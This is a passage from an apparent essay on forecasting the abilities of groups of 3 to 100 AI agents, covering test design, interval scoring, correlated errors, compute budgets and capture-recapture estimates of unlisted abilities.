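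Fan and colleagues answer three main objections. The first is that their method is too laborious, and they reply that simple scores cannot show why a group succeeded. The second is that the method finds only correlations, and they reply that it supplies the data that later studies of causes will need. The third is that studying features separately misses how they work together, and they reply that biologists study individual genes to understand whole organisms. The comparison with genes works only if researchers also test combinations. In the earlier example of the shared record, adding the record alone or the group alone would have shown no gain.

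### Designing a fair test

A fair test could ask forecasters to predict the success rates of groups of 3, 10, 30 and 100 agents on 25 tasks, which makes 100 forecasts. It would work like this:

1. Independent task writers produce new tasks after the model's training has ended, so that neither agents nor forecasters can look up earlier results.
2. Organisers publish the group's instructions, tools and time limit, and declare which resources they will match.
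3. Forecasters see how often single agents succeed on each task. They then give an 80% interval for each group's success rate over 20 runs, and deposit their forecasts with a third party.
4. After the groups of 3 and 10 have run, forecasters see the results and submit new intervals for the groups of 30 and 100.
5. Organisers run the larger groups and publish every result, including failures.

Each group needs two baselines with the same total computation: one agent that works for longer, and the same number of agents working without messaging each other. Forecasters should predict the baselines' results too, because otherwise an error about the model could look like an error about the group. Some forecasters should work unaided and others with computers and AI agents, so that the test shows which kind of observer fails to predict the results.

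#### Scoring the forecasts

If a forecaster's 80% intervals are well judged, about 80 of 100 should contain the result. For independent forecasts, the typical deviation is

√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4

A score between 72 and 88 would therefore be unremarkable. A score of 60 is five typical deviations too low and would happen by bad luck only a few times in a million, so it would show overconfidence.

This calculation holds only if the forecasts are independent, and forecasts about one model are not. If the model is unexpectedly good at teamwork, many intervals will miss the true result together. If the correlation between hits on any two forecasts is 0.1, the typical deviation rises from 4 to about 13, and a score of 60 is no longer strong evidence. Organisers should therefore spread the 100 forecasts over several models and unrelated kinds of task.

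Counting hits also rewards vagueness, since an interval from 0% to 100% never misses. A standard remedy is to score an 80% interval by adding its width to ten times the distance by which it misses, where lower scores are better. An interval from 40% to 60% scores 20 if the result is 55%, and 120 if the result is 70%. An interval from 0% to 100% always scores 100. Organisers should also compare forecasters' errors with those of a simple rule, such as extending the trend from smaller groups, and with the variation between repeated runs.

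The two rounds would separate the weak claim from the strong one. If forecasters did badly with only single-agent results but well after seeing results from small groups, single-agent tests would not have been enough, but people could still have predicted how the larger groups would behave. If their errors in both rounds were much larger than the variation between runs, that would support the strong claim for those tasks and forecasters.

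The test would take a lot of agent time, but it would be possible. At two hours per run, the groups would need about 143,000 agent-hours, and the two baselines would raise the total to at most 429,000. This is about half of what 10,000 agents would use in 88 hours. A first version with five tasks would need a fifth as much time, but it would produce only 20 forecasts per forecaster.

#### What the test would miss

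Twenty runs are too few to reveal rare abilities. If a group does something in 1% of runs, there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in any of the 20. The test also covers only groups of up to 100 agents, existing models and controlled settings. A good score would therefore not show that people can predict the abilities of 10,000 agents on the open internet.

The forecasting exercise covers only tasks that someone wrote down, so its most serious gap is abilities that nobody thought to list. Organisers could partly address this by asking forecasters for a short list of other abilities they expect. Two teams of reviewers who had not seen the lists would then separately search the groups' logs for abilities that single agents lacked. The share of these that appeared on a forecaster's list would be a rough measure of how well that forecaster anticipated them.

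The overlap between the teams' findings would also give a rough idea of how many abilities both had missed. If one team found 30 abilities, the other found 20, and 12 were the same, the estimated total would be 30 × 20 / 12 = 50, and the teams together would have found 38 of them. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the teams search independently and that every ability is equally easy to notice, so it will probably underestimate the total if there are abilities that neither team would recognise.
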